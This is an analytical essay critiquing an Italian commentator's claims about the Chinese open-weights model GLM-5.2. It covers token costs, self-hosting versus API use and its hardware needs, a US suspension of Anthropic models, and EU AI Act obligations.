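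Prices per token also don't reflect how many tokens a model uses. Longo notes that in tests by Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 produced an average of 43,000 output tokens per task, 37,000 of them in reasoning before the answer, compared with 26,000 for the previous version. But he compares its token use only with that of other Chinese models, and he doesn't adjust the one-tenth figure. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) puts the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of its American rivals. Heavier token use could explain part of the gap between the two estimates, but probably not all of it. To cost half as much as GPT-5.5 on the job above, GLM-5.2 would have to produce about 930,000 tokens to GPT-5.5's 200,000.

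### Calling a server or running the model

Longo's argument is stronger when he distinguishes two ways of using a Chinese model. If a company sends requests to Z.ai's servers, its documents and code leave its control and may come under foreign law, with consequences for privacy and trade secrets. The company can also download the model and run it on its own machines or with a cloud provider it trusts. The data then stays where the company wants it, but Longo warns that the company must still find out how Z.ai trained the model and what weaknesses it has.

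He doesn't say that the price and the privacy come from different options. The $1.40 and $4.40 are what Z.ai charges for using its own servers, whereas a company that runs the model itself pays for hardware instead. The download is 1.51 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. An Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model in that form would take eleven of them. GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different ones. Compression can roughly halve the memory needed, but most Italian firms would still have to rent capacity from a cloud provider, at that provider's price.

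The argument for a downloadable model had just become much stronger. Longo reports that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. aivancity's *GLM-5.2, le modèle chinois qui veut bousculer OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* also places the suspension a few days before GLM-5.2's release. Longo adds that the government acted after learning that Chinese and Russian state actors had used the models to find critical vulnerabilities, but he cites no source.

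He is right that no government can switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded, although it could forbid the company to use it. Attackers also benefit because their copies can't be switched off. Axios reported that security researchers feared GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking cheaper and easier to obtain, a danger close to the one Longo had described in *L'Espresso* seven weeks earlier. In June he says only that openness does not remove security problems, which he considers almost entirely from the point of view of the company using the model.

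He advises firms to use models with strong safeguards, audits and human oversight for advanced cybersecurity, regulated data and decisions with legal effects. For programming, document analysis and internal automation, he says they can increasingly use open models, including Chinese ones. The division is sensible, but the categories overlap, since the documents a firm wants analysed may be medical records or job applications. The AI Act assigns risk tiers by use, so a company that screens applicants with GLM-5.2 will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems from December 2027, wherever the model runs.

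Longo's account of the market was soon out of date. Within a month, Il Post's *Gli Stati Uniti temono le intelligenze artificiali cinesi* (2026) described two newer Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, as cheaper than American models and increasingly good substitutes for them.
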